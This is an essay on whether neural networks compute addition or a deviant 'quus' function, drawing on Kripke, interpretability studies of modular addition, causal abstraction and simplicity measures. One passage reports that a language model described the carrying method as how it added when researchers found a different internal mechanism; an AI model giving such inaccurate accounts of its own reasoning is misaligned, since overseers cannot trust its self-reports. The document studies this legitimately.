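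Prompts make this test harder to interpret. A language model might drop carries until someone adds "remember to carry" to the question. The instruction doesn't change the weights, but it may either trigger a procedure the model already had or supply one it lacked.

The leading models' errors in borderline columns are similarly ambiguous. For some models, the errors looked like random slips in a working procedure, but a collection of separate heuristics, each fairly reliable, might produce much the same answers. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers have to find out how the network produces its answers.

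### Is the no-carry verdict unwelcome?

When the speaker is a person, it is hard to accept that she means the no-carry function by "plus". If she did, "Nineteen plus nineteen is twenty-eight" would be true as she uses the words, and a teacher who told her otherwise would be teaching her a new use of "plus" rather than correcting her. If she tried to pay $28 for two books at $19 each, she and the shopkeeper would not be disagreeing about arithmetic. She would also reject this account of what she means, since after counting the fruit she says she got the sum wrong.

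Saying that the network with w = 0 computes the no-carry function raises no such problems. The description is true, exact and useful. Developers can use it to predict that the network will answer 15 for 68 + 57, and to find the weight they need to change. They can still call the network a faulty adder without denying that it computes the no-carry function, because whether it is faulty depends on what they wanted. The error objection is therefore much weaker against a dispositional account of what a network computes than against a dispositional account of what a person means.

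A language model that drops carries irregularly is a harder case. If we fix its decoding rule and floating-point arithmetic, some function matches all its answers, including the errors. But we may only be able to write that function as an enormous table, which wouldn't explain why the model gets 19 + 19 right and 28 + 28 wrong. And if the model tells a customer that 28 + 28 = 46, that statement is false whichever function the network computes.

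## Whether the inner mechanism singles out one rule

A language model's answers may not reveal whether it has a sound procedure for adding or only a collection of shortcuts. One reply to the skeptic is that the algorithm inside a network, rather than its behavior, decides what it computes. On this view, a network with a working procedure for carrying digits computes addition even if it sometimes makes mistakes, and we can work out from the procedure how it would treat sums that nobody has given it. Kripke's speaker tried something similar when she cited the instruction in her head, but she could only offer more words, whereas researchers can examine a network's internal workings.

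An older dispute is about whether neural networks contain the right sort of rules. Barman and colleagues point out that it took the target rule from linguistics, whereas Kripke's argument concerns what determines the target in the first place.

### A network that anyone can test completely

Addition modulo 113 works like the hours on a clock, with 113 subtracted from any total of 113 or more. For example, 68 + 57 is 125, which becomes 125 − 113 = 12. The numbers run only from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and a computer can test a network on all of them. The finitude objection does not arise because no numbers are too large to try.

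For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30% of these questions. It soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden generalization *grokking*.

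A complete table of the network's 12,769 answers would fully describe its behavior, but not how it computes them. Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the network's weights and internal numbers. On their account, the network adds by rotating around a circle. For a whole number k, let w be the angle 360° × k/113. The method is as follows.

1. Turn a into the point on a circle at angle wa, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and do the same with b.
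2. Multiply the coordinates to find the point at the combined angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. Give every possible answer c a score:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

4. Do this for several values of k, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

With k = 1, 68 is at 216.6° and 57 is at 181.6°. Their sum, 398.2°, is the same direction as 38.2°, the position of 12. The score for 12 is the cosine of 0°, which is 1, the maximum. But for any single k, some wrong answer scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to separate the two answers reliably. The network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 12 scores 5 and its neighbor 13 scores about −2.

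Good evidence supports this account. A formula with only these five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the computation, performance fell to chance. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies, it improved slightly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, grokking is the controlled setting in which researchers have most completely demonstrated progress measures, which are numbers that track a mechanism's growth during training.

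Such measures showed that the general method had formed gradually, well before the jump in accuracy. The jump came when training removed the parts that had memorized the examples. For a while the network contained both memorized answers and a general method, so "the algorithm inside it" did not refer to a single algorithm.

### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the rotation method the *clock* and describes another method, the *pizza*, that gives the same answers. The researchers trained networks on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, which can multiply two numbers together, as the clock's second step requires. Others had constant attention, and these seemed to use the pizza method.

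The pizza method also starts with two points on a circle, but it averages them instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the point midway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The point midway between 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8, which is directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock, and both midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every other pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the same line, so the line identifies the answer. In general, the steps are these:

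1. Place a and b on the circle, as in the clock method.
2. Find the midpoint between them.
3. Double the midpoint's angle, so that opposite directions count as the same. A network can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.
4. Give each possible answer c the score |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor in the score is the midpoint's distance from the center. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the center, so the score is 0 for every answer. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, so the networks combine several circles on which different pairs are nearly opposite.

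Researchers can use that factor to tell the methods apart, because the pizza method's score for the correct answer depends on how far apart a and b are, and the clock method's doesn't. On one circle in a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variation in scores and the clock formula 75.4%. Zhong and colleagues also found signs of networks that mix the two methods. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles at all. Others used lines or looping curves.

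So networks with identical tables of answers can use different algorithms, and describing the mechanism shows which one a network uses, something its behavior leaves out. But the clock and the pizza still compute the same function, just as the child with marbles and the clerk with columns do.

Researchers now dispute even whether the clock and pizza algorithms differ. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded one of the original clock networks and found the pizza's disc of midpoints in its first layer. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the clock method is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes clock and pizza networks as two versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder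 Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 7 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5.

Part of this dispute is ordinary underdetermination. Better measurements can settle, for example, whether a network's first layer multiplies coordinates or adds them. But whether two networks use "the same algorithm" also depends on how much detail we ignore. Two clerks who add columns in different handwriting use the same method. If one of them adds from the left and corrects the carries afterward, we could reasonably call their methods the same or different.

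*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out another gap. Zhong and colleagues established the doubling step by running that part of the network on every possible input, but they didn't explain how it doubles. Researchers often explain a mechanism this way, by dividing a network into parts and stating which function each part computes. With 59 numbers, they can check a part completely. When they can't, the skeptic can ask whether the part really doubles or only agrees with doubling on the cases tried, which is the original question applied to one part of the network.

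### How language models add

Language models, which do much besides arithmetic, seem to add by less tidy methods. In 2025, Nikankin and colleagues reported in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that several models rely on a "bag of heuristics". Each unit in a small set responds to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raises the probability of answers that fit it. No single unit computes the sum, but their combined effect usually favors it.

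Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, from the same year, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. One pathway estimates the total, while another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That is how people add, but it doesn't match the mechanism the researchers found. If a speaker's instructions had so little to do with her answers, she would struggle to cite them as the fact that made her mean addition.

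If a model has only a bag of heuristics, it has no sound procedure that sometimes slips, and a wrong answer may simply be the heuristics' combined output for those numbers. But whether the units amount to a bag of heuristics may again depend on how they are described. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports more order in how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Although the model represents the months in a circle, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating around the circle as in the clock method.

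The researchers showed this by *patching*, which means copying part of a network's internal state from one run into another. When they copied the state for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the state for six months after August into an ordinary addition problem, it tended to answer 14. They traced the addition to 28 units, about 0.2% of the units of that kind in one layer. Setting these 28 to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other units of that kind to zero cut it only to 86%.

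The 28 units fall into groups whose responses repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. A unit whose response repeats every 10 numbers responds to something about the last digit, so one could call it a heuristic or part of a circular method.

This work can also show where a mistake occurred. The model gave a wrong answer when asked for the month twenty months after October. On the month questions it got wrong, patching into an addition problem still produced the correct sum (30, in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month, which the table of its answers would not have revealed.

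The mechanism is also compatible with quus-like functions. Patching the state for six months after August sometimes produced 114 instead of 14. All six periods divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 occupy the same position in every cycle. A mechanism with only these cycles would compute addition modulo 100, which agrees with ordinary addition for every total below 100. The model also gets most larger totals right, so something else must compute the hundreds. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their set of 28 units is missing some with longer periods. They did not study how the model converts totals into months.

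*Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares how different language models represent numbers and finds that similar representations can function in fundamentally different ways. The account of Llama-3.1-8B is incomplete, since it covers only the addition step in ordinary sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours.

### The rock that runs a program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that even a complete account of every internal event would not determine which algorithm a thing runs. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it.

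A simple machine alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock sits on the ground from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation and gravity keep changing it slightly. If we call its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and its states during the other three "B", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine would. We could group the rock's states differently to match the sequence of any other machine without inputs.

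Since rocks don't take inputs and give outputs, Putnam made a narrower claim about machines that do. He argued that anything with the right inputs and outputs implements *every* algorithm that has them. If he is right, a network that gives the right answers for addition modulo 59 would run the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm and all the others for that task at once. We would learn nothing from looking inside the network that we couldn't learn from its answers, and the appeal to mechanism would reduce to dispositionalism.

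Chalmers replied that Putnam's grouping covers only what the rock happened to do. An ordinary rock doesn't implement the machine, because a system that does *would* go from A to B however it got into A, and would also make the machine's transitions from states it never actually enters.

He then showed that the test is easier to pass than it looks. Suppose one machine outputs 0 for every number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine also has a complete record of its inputs and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, we can pair each state of the record with a stage of the prime-checking, and the pairing holds for every input the machine might receive. The first machine then counts as checking for primes under Chalmers's revised definition.

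Chalmers's solution was to require that each of an algorithm's variables, which usually number several and affect one another, correspond to a different physical region of the system. The trick with the record then becomes impractical. With three variables, the records triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large as at the start. Chalmers concluded that no physically realistic system could meet the requirement this way. He still wanted to exclude imaginary systems big enough to do so, perhaps by requiring the same causal mechanism behind each kind of step, but he left open how to state that.

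This answers Putnam's claim that everything implements everything. It does not show that each thing implements only one algorithm, and Chalmers never said it did. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, describes an electrical component with two inputs. It emits more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. The table shows what the component computes if 1 stands for any voltage above 5, and if 1 stands for any voltage above 2.5.

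| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | 1 is above 5 | 1 is above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | below 2.5 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1 and 7 | 2.5 to 5 | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 2.5 to 5 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 7 and 7 | above 5 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

On the first reading, the component is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. On the second, it is an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Neither reading relies on a strange grouping of states, and both hold for every input. Shagrir argues that engineers could combine such components into large machines that run two different complex computations at once. The problem of codes therefore arises inside the machine as well as at its inputs and outputs.

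### Swapping states between runs

Interpretability researchers have a more precise version of Chalmers's test, called *causal abstraction*. They write the proposed algorithm as a set of variables, each of which depends on others in a stated way, and propose a translation from the network's internal states to the values of those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a state in the network and translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running it.

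For example, the small recurrent adder's carry after the first column is 1 when it adds 68 and 57, and 0 when it adds 21 and 13. If we copy that 0 into the run for 68 and 57, the column method predicts 115, and the network outputs 115. Researchers repeat such swaps for many pairs of inputs and report how often the prediction is right, which they call interchange intervention accuracy.

In the faulty version, the weight on the carry is 0. The network still computes a carry of 1 for 68 + 57, so someone who only looked for a carry inside it would find one. But copying in a 0 leaves the answer at 15, because no later step uses the carry. The test therefore correctly rejects the column method as an account of that network.

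The result of the same test on the hand-built quus network depends heavily on the choice of inputs. The network has a switch that turns on only when at least one of the numbers being added is 57 or more. The switch is off for all 3,249 training sums, so every swap between those sums fits ordinary addition perfectly. Someone who forced the switch on during 20 + 30 would get 5 and discover that the network doesn't always add, but they would have to think of trying a state that no training sum produces.

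*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes this relation as a definition of what it is for a system to implement an algorithm. The definition relaxes Chalmers's demand for separate regions, since trained networks usually spread each piece of information over many units. The paper describes a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects are the same within both pairs or within neither. The obvious algorithm is to compare the objects in each pair, then compare the results. Researchers could not assign these steps to separate groups of units, but they found the steps after rotating the space of the units' values, which means taking new combinations of the same numbers.

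### Too many algorithms

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how far the test narrows down the candidates, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

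Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found that both passed with perfect scores, each in several places in the network. They also worked in the other direction, first finding many parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, then finding more than one consistent interpretation of the steps inside each. They note that an engineer who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, but the reply to the skeptic does seem to need one, at least if the algorithm is supposed to determine which rule the network follows.

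*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network maps perfectly onto any algorithm if the translation between them can be as complicated as one likes. Geiger and colleagues summarize the assumptions as being that the network gives the right outputs, it is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and its layers lose almost no information. They regard the result as a stronger version of Putnam's argument.

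The assumption about information helps explain why. If every input produces a different internal state, that state identifies the input, and a sufficiently powerful translation can use it to compute the value of any variable in any algorithm. Chalmers's lazy machine became a prime-checker in the same way, through its record of inputs. In both cases the translation performs the computation that we attribute to the machine, as the powers of 2 did when they made the plus network seem to compute quus.

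Sutter and colleagues also tested this on language models. One task was to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Bob met, Bob gave a book to", where the answer is "Ann". With a powerful enough translation, untrained models with random weights scored 100% on the swapping test for an algorithm that does this task. So a network can get a perfect score without being able to do the task, and the score can't be what makes a network follow a rule. As training progressed, however, simpler translations were enough for a perfect score, which suggests that training does add something to the network.

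### Which translations to allow

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations. Most researchers use linear ones, which can rotate and stretch the space of internal values but do little computing of their own. Sutter and colleagues agree that their result does not apply to linear translations, but object that nothing in the definition of causal abstraction justifies the limit. Networks might also store information in nonlinear ways. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that mark a symbol's identity by the direction of an internal vector and its place in a sequence by the vector's size, which no linear translation can separate. They know of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

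Whether a translation is linear doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the word "linear". So if the skeptic objects that a limit on translations is just another rule that needs interpreting, the objection is weak, for the same reason as the one about the plus sign in the network's formula. A better objection is that somebody has to choose the limit. Guardo asked why only some of a speaker's dispositions should count toward what she means, and we can likewise ask why only some translations should count.

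Geiger and colleagues answer that whether the mechanism singles out one rule depends on what we want from an explanation. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some translation maps it onto, but only some of these descriptions help predict what it will do next. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes and faces match. If she really does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage with arrows pointing up or down. A translation that follows how she takes in new objects gives us reason to expect this, but one devised to fit the old examples does not.

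This is a good reason to prefer some translations, and it isn't circular, because we can check the predictions without deciding which rule the child follows. But it mainly concerns evidence, that is, which account of the mechanism to trust when we can't test every input. We can test every input to the network that adds modulo 113, so predictions about new inputs can't favor one account over another, though predictions about further training or damage still might.

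If the codes for inputs and outputs are held fixed, all algorithms that match a network exactly must give the same outputs on the tested inputs. The clock and pizza algorithms can therefore both fit a network without raising doubt about which function it computes on those inputs. For untested inputs, an account of the mechanism can rule out a switch at 57 by showing that the network has none, which Kripke's speaker could not do with her past answers.

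Mistakes are harder to identify from the mechanism. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that matches a simple algorithm except on one pair of inputs, which it wrongly treats as the same. Another algorithm, which includes an exception for that pair, matches the network perfectly. By their definition, the network implements the second algorithm and, strictly speaking, not the first. Similarly, if a language model answers 46 to 28 + 28, a complete and exact account of its mechanism will include whatever produces 46, but nothing in the account will identify that part as a fault.

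They mention two reasons someone might still prefer the algorithm without the exception, though neither concerns how the network arrived at 46. The algorithm is simpler, and simpler descriptions may be better guides to new cases. The larger system around the network may also treat 46 as an error and tend to correct it.

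## Simplicity, naturalness and the bias of training

The definition of quus has a clause about 57 that the definition of addition lacks. Perhaps the speaker meant addition because it is simpler, or because answering 125 goes on in the same way as before, while answering 5 does something new. People similarly think that training a neural network favors simple functions, and that a network that has learned small sums should therefore keep adding when the numbers get bigger.

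Kripke remarked that a Martian might find quus simpler, but his main objection to appealing to simplicity was that there must first be a fact for the hypotheses to be about. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, replies that this objection assumes the skeptic's conclusion, that there is no such fact, before the argument is finished. This seems right, but it gains us little. If there is a fact about what the speaker meant, simplicity may be evidence of it, but we still don't know what the fact is.

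### Lewis on natural properties

David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, gave the difference between plus and quus a bigger role. He thought some properties are objectively more *natural* than others, in that things that share them really resemble one another. Electric charge is among the most natural properties, and green is more natural than grue. Lewis already used this distinction in his account of laws of nature, so he did not invent it for Kripke's puzzle.

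Lewis argued that without naturalness, nobody's thoughts would have definite content. Suppose an account of a woman's beliefs and desires predicts everything she does. Lewis showed how to construct a rival account that predicts the same actions, by swapping possibilities that would look the same to her and lead her to act the same way. On the rival account, she might want dreadful things to happen wherever she isn't looking. Her behavior can't rule this out, so Lewis proposed that, other things being equal, the correct interpretation is the one that assigns her more natural contents.

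Lewis calls quadding "worse by a disjunction" because to quadd is either to add small numbers or to answer 5. If nothing about the speaker favors either interpretation, the default is that she means addition. She could still intend to quadd, for example by explicitly deciding to do so to tease philosophers, but that would take special effort.

Kripke's objection doesn't work against this proposal, because Lewis treats naturalness as part of what makes the interpretation correct, not as evidence of some further fact about what she meant. Similarly, a high mark for style in a diving competition is part of what winning consists in rather than evidence that the diver won.

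The proposal also allows for speakers to make mistakes. Lewis weighs naturalness against fit, so a speaker might mean addition even if another function matches her answers slightly better. But he doesn't say how much weight each should get. The adder who never carries is a hard case, because the no-carry function fits her answers much better than addition does and is nearly as simple.

For a network, naturalness would matter mainly where behavior does not settle which function the network computes. The hand-built quus network outputs 5 for 68 and 57, and a preference for natural functions does not change that. But if a language model correctly answers every sum that fits in its context window, Lewis's default would favor addition over functions that differ from it only on sums too long to fit.

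Scholars disagree about whether Lewis himself gave naturalness a central role in the meaning of words. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson describes the usual reading, that a word means roughly the most natural property consistent with its use. Weatherson notes that Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this reading as a misinterpretation.

### Knowing what one meant

Wright adds his own objection to the appeal to simplicity. A speaker who sees that 125 fits what she meant by "plus" normally just knows what she meant. She does not infer it from her past answers, as a scientist might infer the best explanation of some data. Wright compares her to someone who remembers seeing rain yesterday. A skeptic could make that memory look doubtful too, but only by refusing to let him rely on it and making him argue from damp ground, weather records and present impressions.

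The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the objection to Lewis. Nobody works out what they mean by "+" from a theory of natural properties. We also usually take a speaker's word for what she means, which is hard to explain if objective facts about naturalness help determine her meaning.

A defender of Lewis can reply that people can know something without knowing what makes it true, as someone can know that a glass contains water without knowing any chemistry. The point about authority is harder to answer, but it is a weak objection to a Lewis-style account of networks, because nobody has to rely on a network's own report of which function it computes. Such reports can be wrong, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it adds.

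### Can a function be natural?

Boghossian asks what "natural" could mean when applied to functions. One option is to define it as whatever selects plus over quus. He compares this to defining knowledge as justified true belief plus a further ingredient called "q". Someone who reads the right time from a clock that happens to have stopped exactly twelve hours earlier has a justified true belief that isn't knowledge, and adding "q" to the definition doesn't solve that problem. The other option is to show that the notion of naturalness that explains similarity or laws of nature also covers functions, but Boghossian sees no obvious notion that would do both.

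He also points out an odd consequence of the view that a speaker's dispositions are enough to make her mean plus. It concerns a version of quus that differs from addition only for numbers too large for any human to handle.

1. A good adder's dispositions fit this quus as well as they fit plus.
2. Suppose that she nevertheless means plus, and that anyone with the same dispositions does too.
3. Then a person who meant quus would need different dispositions, and they could differ only for numbers that people can handle.
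4. But for those numbers the two functions agree, so she would have to get quus wrong in order to mean it.

It follows that no human could mean quus by an undefined symbol. Boghossian finds this peculiar and asks what makes plus so special. Lewis could accept the result, since people can still define quus and then mean it. He could also say that plus is special because it is more natural, but that answer is good only if one function can be more natural than another in a clear sense.

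### The length of the shortest program

The best-known attempt to make simplicity exact is due to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

K_L(s) = the length, in bits, of the shortest program in language L that outputs s

The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 0s has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a million random digits usually have no description much shorter than themselves. Similarly, the complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that outputs its value for any input. But as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out, the choice of programming language is still partly subjective.

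The *invariance theorem* limits how much that choice matters. For any two suitable general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every string s,

K_A(s) ≤ K_B(s) + c

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A, that is, a program in A that runs programs written in B. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest B program for s gives an A program for s. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every s. The same argument works in the other direction, usually with a different constant. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, and notes that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

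Plus and quus have short programs, so the constant matters a lot for them. Suppose that plus takes 20 bits in language A and quus takes 60, and that an interpreter for either language written in the other takes 200 bits. The theorem guarantees only that plus takes at most 220 bits in B and quus at most 260, so quus could take 20 bits in B and plus 60. The order is certain to be the same in both languages only if the gap is larger than the sum of the two constants, which is 400 bits, and here the gap is 40.

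It is easy to build languages that reverse the order. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to change just one thing in an existing language so that one very short program produces what used to need a long one. *LT^2C^2* (2013) makes the general point that every sequence has minimal complexity on some machine.

One could measure complexity only in reasonable languages. Kolmogorov supposed that estimates in such languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes his conclusion that the complexity of *War and Peace* is therefore practically unique. But a few hundred bits are far more than the difference between plus and quus, since quus adds only a test, the number 57 (six binary digits) and the number 5 (three). The subject is still open. In *All Kolmogorov complexity functions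 are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) ask whether some of the choices that satisfy the theorem are better than others.

Kolmogorov complexity rules out most of the skeptic's candidates, but the skeptic needs only one that it doesn't rule out. There are infinitely many quus-like functions, and in any one language only finitely many programs are as short as the shortest one for plus, so all but finitely many of these functions are more complex than plus.

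The definition also assumes that it is already settled which function each program computes. Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke's paradox and the Church-Turing thesis*, notes that a Turing machine's basic operations, such as "scan symbol", are as open to deviant readings as "count" was. So program length can't be what first gives a language's symbols their meaning, though someone whose symbols already have meanings could still use it to compare functions.

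### A language built on quus

In Goodman's riddle, a thing is *bleen* if it is blue before the chosen time and green after it. To us, "grue" seems odd because its definition mentions a time. But people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could say the same about "green", which they would define as grue before the chosen time and bleen after it.

Plus and quus are not symmetrical in this way. Suppose a small language lets programs name particular numbers, test whether a number is below 57, and apply a single arithmetical operation. If that operation is plus, a program can compute quus by adding when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise answering 5, but if the operation is quus, no program can compute plus. Quus never gives a value above 56 + 56 = 112, so a program can output only one of its inputs, a number it names, or a number up to 112. If N is larger than 112 and larger than any number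 the program names, the program cannot output N + N, because 2N is none of these.

Quus discards the sums of larger numbers, and nothing in the language can bring them back. To recover plus, the language needs a partner for quus, as "grue" needs "bleen". The partner gives the sum exactly where the second clause of quus gives 5:

x partner y = 5, if x and y are both less than 57

x partner y = x + y, otherwise

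Plus then equals quus when both numbers are below 57, and equals quus's partner otherwise. As the table shows, the true mirror image of quus and its partner is the pair of plus and the constant 5.

| To define | Both numbers below 57 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| quus | plus | 5 |
| partner | 5 | plus |
| plus | quus | partner |
| 5 | partner | quus |

We can define quus and its partner from plus and some numerals, but we can't define plus from quus and the same numerals. So it is misleading to say that plus looks as odd to someone who uses quus as quus does to us.

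The skeptic still has two replies. The first is that a richer language can define plus using quus, which makes the program for plus longer than the one for quus. If programs can split numbers into digits, they can use quus to add each column, and the result is always right because no column totals more than 19. The second is that simplicity can be measured by the work involved. Adding two 1,000-digit numbers by columns takes 1,000 steps, whereas quadding them only requires noticing that they have more than two digits. By that standard, the Martian who finds quus simpler has a good case.

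### Extending a function in the same way

Another approach defines "going on in the same way" directly, without measuring the length of anything. In *Filter Equivariant Functions*, Owen Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025) do this for functions that turn one list into another. They begin with Kripke's puzzle and ask why, given that reversing [2, 3] yields [3, 2], we should expect [2, 4, 3] to become [3, 4, 2] rather than, say, stay unchanged.

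A function on lists is *map equivariant* if replacing items before applying it gives the same result as replacing them afterwards, whatever the replacement. For example, if such a function turns [2, 3] into [3, 2], it must also turn [2, 4] into [4, 2], because we can replace 3 with 4. A function is *filter equivariant* if deleting items before applying it gives the same result as deleting them afterwards, for every way of choosing items by their value.

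Together the two conditions settle the longer case. Call the unknown result for [2, 4, 3] R.

1. By map equivariance, [2, 4] becomes [4, 2], and [4, 3] becomes [3, 4].
2. Deleting 3 from R must leave [4, 2], so 4 comes before 2.
3. Deleting 2 from R must leave [3, 4], so 3 comes before 4.
4. R is therefore [3, 4, 2].

The quus-like answer [2, 4, 3] fails because deleting 4 from it leaves [2, 3], not [3, 2]. The same reasoning works for lists of any length, so the example of [2, 3] alone determines the whole function, provided the function satisfies both conditions.

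Filter equivariance makes only one kind of sameness precise, since some perfectly regular functions don't satisfy it. One function in the paper repeats the first item once, the second twice and the third three times, so that [3, 7, 5] becomes [3, 7, 7, 5, 5, 5]. Deleting the 3 from the output leaves [7, 7, 5, 5, 5], but deleting it from the input makes the function return [7, 5, 5]. Column addition is also excluded, because a filter-equivariant function never outputs an item that wasn't in its input, and adding 8 and 7 produces the digits 1 and 5.

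Addition has a similar symmetry, however. Raising either number by 1 always raises the sum by 1. That condition, together with the fact that 0 + 0 = 0, determines the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 upward. Quus violates it, because 56 quus 56 is 112 but 57 quus 56 is 5. So there is a clear sense in which addition is uniform across all numbers and quus isn't, which partly answers Boghossian's question about natural functions.

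But the condition relies on the ordinary idea of the next number. If we swap 125 and 126 throughout arithmetic, as in the deviant code for the plus network, 124 is followed by 126, then 125, then 127. Moving either input up one step in this order also moves the answer of the swapped addition up one step, so swapped addition treats all numbers alike by the standard of that order. The symmetry excludes quus but can't exclude addition under another labeling unless something has already settled which labeling is right. Owen Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that a skeptic could question their symmetries too, and they do not claim to have solved the philosophical problem.

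### Why a learner needs a bias

Whatever philosophers conclude about naturalness, a trained network extends its examples to new inputs in some way. The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in 1996, shows that the examples alone cannot make one way better than another. If every possible function is equally likely to be the target, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on inputs outside the training set.

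For example, suppose a function answers yes or no to each of eight questions, and a learner has seen five of the answers. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to answer the remaining three. Whatever the learner predicts, it will get all three right in one of these cases, two right in three cases, one right in three cases and none right in one case. Averaged over the eight cases, it gets half the answers right, the same as it would by tossing a coin.

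A learner can do better only if some functions are more likely than others to be the target and the learner's inductive bias favors those functions. Like Goodman's riddle, the theorem concerns evidence. It doesn't show that there is no fact about which function is the target or which function the trained learner computes.

Until about a decade ago, a common explanation of why networks generalize was that they are too limited to memorize their examples and so have to find a pattern. In 2017, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues undermined this explanation in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They trained image classifiers on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, after replacing the correct labels with random ones. A version of the Inception network learned all 50,000 random labels, but scored about 10% on new photographs, no better than chance. The same design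 also learned all the correct labels when trained on them, and scored about 86% on new photographs.

The network could therefore have memorized the correct labels without learning anything that applied to new photographs. It could represent an enormous number of functions that fit the training set and fail elsewhere, but training did not usually produce one of them.

### What random weights compute

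Part of the explanation is that some functions correspond to far more settings of the weights than others. One can check this by hand for a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. If each weight and the bias can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings, and there are 16 possible functions from the two inputs to the output. An even spread would give each function one or two settings, but 12 settings give the function that always outputs 0, and 4 give the one that always outputs 1. Eleven other functions get one setting each, and three get none.

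One of these three is XOR, which is easy to describe (exactly one input is 1), but no choice of weights lets a single unit compute it. Simplicity for a network therefore depends on how the network is built, and may differ from simplicity for a person or in a programming language.

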